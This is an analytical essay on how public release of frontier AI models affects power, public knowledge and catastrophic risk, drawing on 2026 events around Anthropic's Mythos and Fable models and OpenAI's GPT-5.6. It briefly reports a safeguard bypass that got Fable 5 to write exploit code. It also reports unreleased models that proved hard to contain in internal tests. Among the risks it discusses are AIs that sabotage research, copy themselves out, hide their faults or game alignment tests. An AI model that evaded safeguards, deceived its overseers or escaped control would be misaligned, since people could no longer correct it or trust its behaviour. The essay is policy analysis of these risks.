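# Broad Deployment of Advanced AI: Its Effects on Power, Public Knowledge and Catastrophic Risk

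## What broad deployment means and what it is compared with

Broad deployment of an artificial intelligence (AI) model means making it usable by the general public. A developer can run the model on its own computers and offer access over the internet, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Anthropic does with Claude. It can also publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. Alternatively, it can keep a finished model to itself or share it only with selected users. This choice became a public controversy in 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government each held back new models, largely because the models were skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. People disagree about whether broad deployment makes catastrophe more or less likely, partly because they have different forms of release in mind and different ideas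 of what would happen without it.

### Forms of access

| Form of access | Who can use the model | Who can watch its use | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The developer's staff, and AI agents working for them | The developer | The developer, though the weights remain and a thief could take them |
| Limited access | Selected outsiders, such as security teams, researchers or governments | The developer, sometimes through monitoring inside the customer's own systems | The developer |
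| Public hosted service | Anyone who signs up where the service operates | The developer | The developer, within hours |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Only whoever runs the copy | Nobody |

Internal deployment matters even when no outsider uses the model, because it includes using the model to develop the next one. Outsiders mostly know only what the company tells them about it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, objected to this in January 2025. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that companies that build in secret impose risks on people without their knowledge. It also explains that withdrawing a model from internal use removes only some of the risk. The risks of using the model end, but somebody may steal the weights as long as they exist.

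Under limited access, the developer chooses who can use a model and sets the terms. The best-known case is Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, which gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to companies that maintain widely used software. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic extended access to more than 40 other organisations.

With a public hosted service, the developer no longer picks its users, but their requests still pass through its systems. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes the safeguards a company can use in this arrangement. OpenAI trains the model to refuse prohibited requests. Automated classifiers then check the output as the model generates it, and in riskier cases the system can pause while a larger model reviews the conversation to determine whether to show the user the answer. Flagged activity can also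 lead to a review of other conversations on the same account, which helps OpenAI distinguish a persistent attacker from a security professional asking similar questions.

Almost none of a hosted model's safeguards still work once its weights are openly released. Users can run the model without the developer's filters and retrain it to stop refusing requests, and the developer has no accounts to close and can't recall copies. Evidence that a hosted model is hard to misuse is therefore only weak evidence that the same model would be hard to misuse as a download.

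Even a hosted release is less reversible than the table suggests. Withdrawing the model stops future use, but users still know about any software flaws it has already found, and rival developers can still train their own models on outputs they saved.

One model can also have two levels of access. Anthropic sells a public version as Fable and a version with fewer safeguards, for approved users, as Mythos. Describing access to such a model requires specifying which capabilities each group can use.

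### The internal-public gap

The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between the best model a company uses itself and the best one the public can use. Claude Mythos Preview is one example. According to its system card, or technical safety report, Anthropic began using an early version internally on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review meant to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. This was the first time Anthropic had held such a review before internal use. The system card describes the model as significantly more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the company's previous risk report. The public could not use a Mythos-class model until June 9, 105 days after internal use began.

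Measuring the lag in days is convenient because outsiders can sometimes observe it, but the definition concerns capability, and the same lag can mean a larger or smaller difference in capability. If models improve twice as fast, a lag of 105 days means roughly twice as large a difference.

Safeguards add a further gap between public and approved users, and its size depends on the task. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, the public Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%, a difference that Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes to tasks that trigger Fable's safeguards. A scientist outside the approved group loses almost nothing on work of that kind, but a security researcher who wants to build a working exploit loses the capability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos.

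### The decisions of 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7. The software developer Simon Willison quoted the company as saying that it did not plan to make the model generally available, though it hoped eventually to let users deploy models of the same class at scale. The company said it restricted the model because it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's safety policy did not require the restriction, and the company rated overall catastrophic risk as low in the system card. Its concern was narrower: the same skill would help attackers if everyone had it at once, so the company gave defenders access first. By early June it had invited about 150 more organisations, as Engadget reported in *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

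On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to set up a voluntary framework for AI companies to give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before wider release, according to Fortune (2026).

A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that an export-control directive arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on June 12. The directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, three days after Fable 5's public release.

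According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

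Meanwhile OpenAI had faced a milder version of the same problem. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, as Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said it had agreed because this was the quickest route to a broad release, and that such a process should not become the long-term default. It released the model to the public on July 9, after further testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

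Sources disagree about whether the government licensed the release. A White House official told Axios that no permission was required or granted and that the timing was up to the companies (*Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, takes the opposite view in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and adds that the administration reportedly finalised its framework in early August without publishing it. The order may well be voluntary on paper, but OpenAI accepted government approval of each customer after expecting at most a staggered release without it.

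The argument changed again on November 24, when Axios published *Scoop — AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. They also said that many employees no longer believe their companies can release the models safely. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so harmed its own interests.

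The sources are anonymous, and it is unclear from the report how many employees hold these views. There is stronger evidence that a large gap exists, because the companies have shown some of what their unreleased models can do. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

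The Mythos line is now a poor example of AI that a company keeps to itself. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations through two application schemes, one for security teams and one for life scientists. It charges $8 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads), compared with $25 for Mythos Preview in April. By default it keeps customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse. Since November 30 verified security teams in the US public sector have also had access through Amazon's government cloud, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). Anthropic offers the public the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, under the name *Claude Fable 5.2*, through paid plans, its developer platform and cloud services. Most people still cannot get the version with fewer safeguards, or any newer models the company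 has not announced.

### Compared with what?

Judging a release requires comparing what would happen if the public got the model with what would happen under some alternative. The release's harms and benefits count only to the extent that they would not have occurred under that alternative. The judgment therefore depends heavily on the choice of alternative, which people often leave unstated.

If the developer keeps the same model for internal use, most misuse by outsiders goes away, but METR lists three dangers that remain: someone may steal the model, employees may misuse it, and the model may pursue goals its developers did not intend, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's computers. Mills attributes some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents to unreleased models, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.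 An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A fair comparison therefore weighs the added risk from public users against what the public would lose without access, and counts the internal risks in both cases. Those internal risks may differ between the two cases, because wide use may expose faults that a company would otherwise miss, or may speed up rivals.

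A second possibility is that a rival releases something similar a few months later. Events in 2026 give a rough estimate of that delay. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of its GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws, while using about a third as many output tokens. OpenAI published that result 80 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the public could use Sol 93 days after the announcement. On this one benchmark, withholding Mythos Preview therefore delayed public access to a comparable model by about three months. The delay was probably longer for the most dangerous uses, because Sol did not produce a complete working exploit on its own in OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, and it was released to the public with safeguards. Under this comparison, a restriction's value depends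 on what people do during the delay, and it achieves very little if nobody uses the time.

Sometimes another route to the same capability already exists. When Anthropic examined the Amazon report, it found that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If that is right, switching Fable 5 off removed no capability of the kind that had prompted the order. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, which concerns only one technique and does not show what a more thorough bypass of the safeguards would have unlocked. The company has since proposed rating such bypasses partly by how far they take a user beyond existing tools.

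The remaining alternative is that the model does not exist at all, which requires a decision not to train it. By the time anyone is debating release, the model has already been trained. Withholding it then leaves it in existence, though many people seem to picture a world without it when they call a model too dangerous to release.

### Delaying release and delaying development

A policy could move at least three dates in a model's history: when training starts, when the company begins to use the model, and when the public gets it. Delaying the start of training pushes back everything after it. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic moved only the date of public release and began using the model internally in February. The export controls of June also covered foreign employees, so they may have slowed internal use, but they did not delay development. Anthropic told Mills that it had postponed pretraining,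 the first and largest stage of training, for a recent model to allow for more security.

Much regulation applies to the last date. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a transparency report that includes assessments of catastrophic risk before they publicly deploy a frontier model. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog essay from around the end of June 2026, raises the concern that such rules lengthen the public's wait while the company continues development and internal use. The essay tentatively opposes delaying release unless developers also slow both of these. It describes Mythos as unreleased after four months, which was accurate for Mythos Preview but omits the three days in June when the public had Fable 5.

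Two proposals from late 2026 use a "delay" in different ways. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a legal waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. This would slow development without setting a release date. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) accepts the waiting period but adds a release requirement, so that no model could help build its successor until the public had had it for at least 90 days. A company that thought a model unfit for release would therefore have to give up using it to build the next one. People who mainly fear what companies do in private will welcome that consequence, while those more concerned about public misuse will worry that it pushes companies to release models they would rather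 have kept back.

### The claims in dispute

Supporters of broad deployment claim two benefits:

- It spreads power, because people outside a few companies and governments get to use the most capable models too.
- It improves societal epistemics, meaning how well a society finds out what is true, shares it and acts on it, because people can see for themselves what AI does and can use it to reason.

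Critics point to three ways in which it could go wrong:

- Persuasion, or changing what people believe or do by communicating with them, becomes cheap enough for anyone to attempt on a mass scale, by honest or dishonest means.
- Takeover, the illegitimate seizure of decisive political control, becomes easier for people who use AI and for misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers and users did not intend.
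- Offense-dominant capabilities, which help attackers more than defenders can offset at similar cost even when both sides have them, reach everyone who would use them to attack.

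## Whether access for everyone spreads power

The claim that broad deployment spreads power depends on three premises:

1. Capable AI gives economic and political power to the people who use it.
2. Broad deployment puts capable AI in the hands of many people.
3. When many people have the same AI, the power it gives them offsets the power it gives to those best placed to use it.

If all three premises are true, no small group gains a decisive lead through AI. Supporters often leave the last one unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. A model could help everybody and still help the largest firms and governments most, and power over other people depends on relative gains. If every company in an industry doubles its output, customers are better off, but no company has gained leverage over its rivals.

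### Five things that "spreading power" can mean

Releasing a model might let people use it, afford as much use as they need, set its rules, receive the income it produces, or count on keeping their access. Hosted services and open weights differ on most of these.

| What people might gain | Hosted service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | Yes, wherever the developer offers it | Yes, on suitable hardware or through a company that hosts a copy |
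| Enough of it | As much as they can buy at the developer's price | As much computing as they can pay for |
| Control of its rules | No: the developer sets them, sometimes under government pressure | Yes, for a copy they run themselves |
| The income | They keep what they earn by using it, and the developer collects the fees | They keep what they earn by using it, and suppliers of computing collect the fees |
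| Security from being cut off | No | Yes, for a copy on their own hardware, but with no right to the next version |

Hosted access to a model can be insecure. Users of Fable 5 lost access when Anthropic switched the model off in June 2026, while a copy on their own machines would have kept working. Few people own hardware that can run the strongest open models, so most would have to rent it or pay a company that hosts a copy. Their access would still be more secure than that of Fable's users, because several companies can host the same weights and customers can move between them.

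Very few people can control the rules for a model, however many use it. A Knight First Amendment Institute essay that treats AI as a normal technology rather than an impending superintelligence lists who might hold control, from most to least centralised: governments, model developers, application developers, the organisations that deploy a system, and end users. The developer makes most of the decisions about a hosted model, but when the weights are open, those decisions pass to whoever runs a copy, including people who want to remove its safeguards.

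Broad deployment can spread the use of AI while concentrating the money made from it. Neither kind of release gives the public a share of the developer's profits, and each subscription to a hosted service adds to the income the developer can spend on training its next model.

### Who uses AI

By the second quarter of 2026, 18.8% of the world's working-age people were using generative AI, according to Microsoft figures in IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The share was 33.0% in the United States and 64.3% in Singapore. The Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026), citing the same update, reported 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates and 13.4% in Thailand. The second premise is therefore true of a large minority of people, most of whom have had access for only a few years.

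Microsoft divides the world into a richer Global North and a poorer Global South. The earlier figures below come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and the latest come from IT之家.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Difference in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
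| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes this as a widening divide, and the gap in percentage points did grow. But use grew by about a quarter in both regions over the period, so the ratio between them barely changed. The South is not catching up, but it is not falling behind as fast as the gap in percentage points suggests.

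Much of the gap comes from differences that existed before AI. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, such as electricity and an internet connection. In the first-quarter figures, 70.1% of people in the North have basic digital skills, against 48.2% in the South. Dividing AI users by people with those skills gives about 39% in the North and 32% in the South, a much smaller difference. This calculation is rough, because it assumes that every AI user has the skills and mixes slightly different populations. But it suggests that a reliable connection would help many people more than another model would.

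Better models can also help. South Korea's share rose from 37.1% to 40.6% in a single quarter, and Microsoft attributes part of the recent growth in Asia to models that work better in Asian languages. On a standard test of general knowledge, accuracy in Japanese rose from about 50% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to about 80% with GPT-4o.

These figures count anyone who used a generative AI product during the period. Someone who asked a free chatbot one question counts the same as a programmer who runs AI agents all day, so the figures probably understate the inequality.

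Use of one product, Claude, is also uneven across countries. Anthropic found in September 2025 that Singapore's share of Claude use was 4.6 times its share of the world's working-age population. The ratio was 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. On average, a working-age person in Singapore therefore used Claude about 23 times as much as one in Nigeria.

Anthropic also found that 1% higher income per person went with 0.7% higher use of Claude per person. At that rate, a country twice as rich as another would use Claude about 60% more per person. Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, reanalysed the company's data and found that income explains use poorly among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. Income still predicts the gap in use between the richest and poorest countries, but something else must account for the differences among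 middle-income countries.

More recently, Anthropic (2026) found that the top 20 countries' share of per-capita use had risen from 45% to 48%, while within the United States the share of the ten highest-usage states had fallen from 40% to 38%. Access seems to even out more easily inside a rich country than between rich and poor ones. Anthropic also reports that early users favour high-value work such as coding, while later ones ask about a wider range of subjects, including sports and home maintenance. Given that difference, it would be hard to justify counting the later users as equal holders of economic power.

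### Whether using AI makes people more powerful

The clearest evidence for the first premise comes from software. Developers uploaded code changes to GitHub, the main site for sharing code, 380 million times in the first quarter of 2026, up 78% from a year earlier, according to Microsoft. Merged contributions associated with AI agents rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026. These figures measure activity, and a lot of the code may be worth little, but such tools very likely give their users some economic advantage.

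Experiments differ in which users benefit most. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant, which raised the number of issues they resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less skilled agents became faster and better, while the most skilled gained a little speed and lost a little quality. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Nicholas Otis and colleagues, 2023), an AI adviser had no clear effect on average for small-business owners in Kenya, because those who had been doing well improved and those who had been struggling did worse. One plausible reason for the difference is that a support agent gets a suggested reply to a well-defined question, whereas a business owner has to decide what to ask and which advice to follow.

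Both experiments used models far weaker than those of 2026, so the size of the effects has probably changed. Even with newer models, such experiments would be limited evidence about power. An assistant that helps the weakest support agents most makes the agents more equal to each other without making them more equal to their employer. The employer may keep most of the extra income and may eventually need fewer agents.

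### Why equal access need not mean equal power

Two people with the same model can get quite different results, because models do better on many tasks when they use more computing as they run. Researchers call this computing "inference compute" to distinguish it from the computing used in training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites an estimate that using ten times as much inference compute on a task can improve performance as much as using 3 to 10 times as much compute in pre-training. The gains often level off after a few tenfold increases in inference compute. They are largest on tasks with checkable answers, such as some mathematics and programming, and on long tasks that need methodical reasoning.

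A developer pays for training once, and every user of the model gets the improvement, but each user has to pay for extra inference every time. Ord pointed out that OpenAI already charged ten times as much for access to the versions of its models that used the most inference compute. In an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord recalled Andy Warhol's remark that the president and the bum on the corner drink the same Coke, and said of AI, "I think that era is over."

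Part of Ord's report assumes that trained models stay at roughly the level of GPT-5 or improve slowly. Models have since improved a great deal, but the point about unequal users doesn't depend on that assumption. As long as extra inference still helps, people who can pay for more of it will get more from the same model.

Inference costs also limit how far open weights can equalise power. If most of the cost of a good answer comes from running the model, free weights save the user relatively little. Ord concludes that this would somewhat reduce both the benefits and the risks of open weights. The exception is a user who needs only a few very good answers, such as Ord's example of somebody seeking information about chemical or biological weapons. A small newspaper investigating one company is in a similar position, because it can afford to spend heavily on a single question even though it could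 never match the company's total budget.

Rich users also have other things that make a model more useful, such as private data, staff who can check the results, and capital to act on them. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the research organisation Forethought, told 80,000 Hours that AI could make it easier to turn money into work. At present, a billionaire who wants more done has to find suitable people, persuade them to do it, and manage an organisation that gets less efficient as it grows. Buying more copies of an AI avoids most of this, at least until computing power runs short. Hadshar would not worry about concentration of power if everyone gained equally from AI, but she expects the rich will have much more computing power and the best models will not be public.

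### Why cheaper AI helps both small and large users

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why the falling cost of computing might not solve the problem. The performance a developer gets for its spending on training compute rises over time, because chips improve and better algorithms need less computing. For instance, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but $5 by 2021.

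An increase in efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance. If efficiency rises tenfold, a model that used to cost $100 million to train costs $10 million, and smaller companies can build it. But a company that still spends $100 million gets a model that would previously have cost $1 billion, so it stays ahead of the companies that have just reached the old frontier.

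The value of this lead depends on the task. Software could recognise handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, and a slightly better classifier would hardly be worth paying for. On tasks like that, the leader has almost no room to improve, so others catch up. But when the reward comes from beating an opponent, as in algorithmic trading or a court case, a small advantage can decide the outcome. Pilz and colleagues add that leaders may keep dominating a market after their technical advantage has faded, for example by building AI into products that customers already depend on.

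The model is conceptual and doesn't estimate the size of either effect. It assumes that everyone's spending stays constant and that efficiency improvements reach everyone equally. In practice, the largest developers have raised their spending faster than others and may keep some discoveries to themselves, so the real gap is probably wider than the model implies.

The model also assumes that people can use only AI they have trained themselves. Broad deployment removes that restriction, so a charity that could never afford a training run can use AI that someone else trained. Its smaller training budget then no longer matters, but it still has less to spend on running the AI than richer organizations do.

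### A small group and a large firm

Suppose a residents' group and a property company are on opposite sides of a planning inquiry, and both use AI to prepare their cases. The group can spend $500 on AI and the company $500,000. Each case gets a score for quality, which rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in spending. A new model adds 20 points over the older public one at the same cost. With the older model, the group's $500 buys a score of 30. These numbers are invented, but the example combines the effects that Ord and Pilz and colleagues describe.

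| Situation | Residents' group ($500) | Company ($500,000) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the company has the new model | 30 | 80 | 50 |
| Both have the new model | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| Both have it, and running costs fall tenfold | 60 | 90 | 30 |
| The same, but points above 80 are worthless | 60 | 80 | 20 |

Release narrows the gap from 50 points to 30 without taking anything away from the company. The remaining 30 points come entirely from the company spending 1,000 times as much, since each tenfold increase in spending is worth 10 points. Cheaper computing then helps both sides equally, unless the company has reached a level where further improvement is useless.

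Whether the remaining gap matters depends on how the inquiry reaches its decision. If 50 points is enough to find a serious error in the company's traffic study, release gives the residents something they lacked, and the company cannot remove the error by spending more. If the inspector prefers the stronger case, the company still wins. The third premise is therefore most plausible when people use AI to understand their situation and check what powerful organisations tell them, and least plausible in direct contests.

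The table makes the residents' position look stronger than it is in some ways. It omits the company's lawyers and private surveys. It also omits the model's developer, which may already be using a successor that neither side can buy.

### How power could concentrate without a coup

Much discussion of AI and concentrated power is about coups and AI systems secretly loyal to one person. Hadshar takes those risks seriously but argues that power could also concentrate gradually, through the economy.

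Most people have some leverage now because others need their work. They can strike, and governments depend on taxing their earnings. If AI eventually does nearly all economically valuable work, people lose this leverage, while those who own AI can buy as much labour as they can afford. A government that gets most of its revenue from the AI sector would have less reason to serve its citizens. Hadshar cites others who call this the "intelligence curse", by analogy with the resource curse, in which governments that get their revenue from oil or diamonds often neglect or exploit their people.

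Formal democracy could survive all of this. In Hadshar's illustration for the United States, elections continue, but parties rely on biased AI systems from large technology companies to choose their candidates. The candidates compete to offer the best handouts, and voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe.

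Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI and Harvard, argues in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) that a permanent underclass could not last in a country that remains democratic, because the government has to respond when voters are in economic pain. Pensioners and unemployed people can vote today, even though nobody depends on their work. Hadshar also expects governments to redistribute some of the gains, but thinks people who live on handouts have no way to resist if the government's intentions change.

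The disagreement is about whether people keep political control once nobody needs their labour, and there is no direct evidence either way. Norway is rich in oil and remains democratic, perhaps because its institutions were strong before the oil money arrived. But on Hadshar's rough figures, oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue, compared with about 70% in the Gulf states, and AI might one day provide nearly all of a country's revenue. There are also too few oil states to settle the question. Hadshar is fairly uncertain about how events would unfold. Manual work may become more valuable before it becomes less valuable, which would give workers time to strengthen their institutions. If AI stopped improving now, Hadshar would not expect extreme concentration of power.

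Broad deployment does little to prevent this kind of concentration. Someone who has lost a job to AI doesn't regain leverage by subscribing to the same AI. Wide release might even speed the process up, since employers need access to a model before they can replace staff with it. Broad deployment can, however, reduce a different danger that Hadshar describes, in which the powerful understand events far better than everyone else and use this advantage to get their way.

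### Whether withholding AI concentrates power more

This doesn't mean that withholding a model would spread power better. In the planning example, the residents are worse off when only the company has the new model, and a developer that keeps a model to itself has an even larger advantage over everyone else.

Barak argues against restricting AI to a "chosen few". More control over AI may reduce some risks while wider distribution may reduce others, so a measure that reduces one danger can make another worse. He accepts narrow restrictions that address specific, measurable risks, but objects to broad ones based on hypothetical risks.

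One of Barak's scenarios shows how restrictions and economic inequality might combine. Job losses turn the public against AI, and the construction of data centres slows. Companies reserve their scarce computing power for the most lucrative clients, which separates the "compute rich" from the "compute poor". Then a terrorist group uses AI in an attack, and the US government stops the general release of new models, so only AI companies and national security agencies can use the best ones. China starts a secret programme, and eventually one side is tempted to strike first. Barak presents this as an illustration and doesn't claim it is likely. But one step came closer to happening in November 2026, when Mills reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

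Barak's more practical concern is oversight. In the United States, the executive branch has adapted to AI faster than Congress and the courts, and may therefore act faster than they can check it. Barak wants oversight bodies, journalists and ordinary citizens to have strong models too. Limited access could in principle serve courts and newspapers, but somebody would have to choose which newspapers, a choice that a public release avoids. When OpenAI first released GPT-5.6, the government approved the participating companies. A government that wanted to avoid scrutiny could use the same kind of arrangement to exclude its critics.

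Barak's second argument is less convincing. If a model is reliable enough for national security work or for training its successor, Barak says, developers should be able to make it safe enough for the public. But trusted staff and a billion strangers put different demands on a model. Barak acknowledges this and replies that failures in closed settings are easier to miss. That is a good reason to worry about internal use, but it doesn't show that public use is safe. Barak also works for a company that sells access to AI, although he states in the essay that his opinions are personal.

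The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that policies limiting how many organisations can obtain powerful AI reduce competition and concentrate the market. They also create single points of failure, since a flaw in one model affects every application built on it. The essay compares this to the worms that spread in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. This supports having many developers more than it supports any particular release, because a popular hosted model can itself become a single point of failure. The essay also acknowledges that promoting competition and open releases might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and recommends promoting them cautiously.

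How much power a release spreads depends on what would have happened without it. If a rival would have released a similar model three months later, the public gets access three months sooner. The gain is much larger if the developer would otherwise have kept the model for its own use. But the gain is smaller if the developer has already built something better, because it could release each model as it becomes obsolete, collect the income and keep its lead. Patel's proposed release requirement targets that lead.

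## Whether release makes the public and outside experts better informed about AI

Outsiders can't study a model that its developer keeps to itself. Supporters of broad deployment therefore argue that release improves public knowledge of AI itself, apart from anything people learn by asking a model about other subjects. In their view, users find out what the model can do, outside researchers find faults that the developer's staff missed, and governments hear about both and respond sooner than they otherwise would.

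The events of June 2026 partly fit this account. Within three days of Fable 5's public release, Amazon researchers reported a way around its safeguards and the US government acted on the report. But Anthropic later found that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, so the government, though quick to respond, may have misjudged how much of the reported finding was new.

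### Kokotajlo's argument against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, made a detailed case against secret development in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. There is a good chance that a company will train AGI before 2030. By default, only a few teams and the company's leaders and security staff will know about it for some months.
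2. The leaders will try to prolong the secrecy, because publicity could bring a backlash, a shutdown or harder competition. Meanwhile they will use the system to build more powerful ones.
3. A few dozen people will therefore have to work out whether the AI is trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials will decide which warnings to take seriously.
4. Hurried, largely automated development will probably produce at least a few AIs that try to stop people from noticing their faults. Once AIs are more capable than people and have wide permissions, one such failure could be catastrophic.
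5. The likeliest outcome is therefore a misaligned superhuman AI that the people in charge believe is aligned. If they do manage to align it, they will hold unprecedented power.

The record since then supports the first two premises only in part. Kokotajlo guessed that the public usually heard of a frontier capability three to nine months after it first existed. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after it began using the model internally, although the capability must have existed somewhat earlier. Anthropic has also let outsiders measure how much AI speeds up its research, which a company determined to keep secrets would not do. But much of what the public knows about the strongest unreleased models comes from the anonymous employees who spoke to Mills.

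The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Extra reviewers help only if they can find the faults, and an AI that hides its goals well enough might fool ten thousand researchers as easily as thirty.

Kokotajlo used to think openness was harmful because it would cause an intense race, which somebody would win by neglecting safety or by using AGI to seize power. He now thinks rivals are racing about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out whatever the American public is told. He points out that the Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project while Congress was kept in the dark. He also concluded that he had underrated the danger of concentrated power, and that his view of openness was too simple, because a company can reveal a great deal without publishing a model's weights.

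His proposal is therefore a compromise that stops short of broad deployment. Companies would publish their best internal test scores and maintain a public safety case, a document explaining why they believe they are not endangering people. Employees could criticise the safety case without asking permission. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model still in internal use.

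Kokotajlo estimates that these measures would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the safety case and the search for misalignment. This is reasonable as a headcount, since 10,000 outsiders are more than 300 times as many people as 30 insiders. The gain in useful scrutiny could be much smaller, because many outsiders would work part-time and know less about how the company trained the model. Kokotajlo also accepts that the same small group would still make the decisions, though after hearing from a wider range of people.

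### Learning about a model without using it

Public release is one of several ways to inform outsiders, and each leaves something hidden.

| Route | Who can examine the model | What outsiders still cannot see | What rivals gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | Anyone | Training records, newer internal models and whatever the safeguards block | A research tool, and outputs to train on |
| Published internal scores | Nobody outside the company | Behaviour that the chosen tests miss | A sign of what is possible |
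| Access for vetted researchers | Up to thousands of people | Training records, unless the company shares them | Little, unless researchers pass on outputs |
| Assessors inside the company | A handful of people | Whatever the company declines to show or publish | Little, if the company can redact |

People can learn some important facts about AI without using a model. METR gave the example of image generators without safeguards, which can produce extremely realistic pictures of any scene. Someone who knows such generators exist can be suitably wary of pictures without ever having generated one.

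A published measurement can also show a trend that is hard to see from using one model. METR estimates the longest task each model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human programmer. The newsletter Understanding AI reports estimates of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. It says METR's chart has done a lot to create the impression that progress is accelerating.

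In November 2026, scores for unreleased models showed that AI was progressing faster than public releases suggested, which outsiders could not have learned by using the public models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the public models alone were consistent with Mythos being a single jump in an otherwise unchanged pace of progress. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) That explanation no longer fit once METR's chart included Anthropic's internal models.

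Published figures also give outsiders something specific to debate. Thomas Kwa of METR used Anthropic's published figures for the second quarter of 2026 to estimate how much AI was helping the company's researchers, and noted that others at METR disagreed with the conclusion.

Test scores are less informative about whether a model is safe. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) warns that a model may do well on alignment tests only because its training taught it to game them. The company also chooses which scores to publish. But millions of users will try things that no test designer thought of, which is probably the best reason to think that public use reveals something that tests don't. *Beware delaying public deployment* relies on a similar idea for its guess that limited access misses most of the benefits of full release.

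### Access for outside researchers

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) observes that the research community understands internally deployed systems least, although these may be the most capable. Cleo Nardo's *Third-party model access* (2026) uses the term "model access gap" for the difference between what company staff and outside researchers can use.

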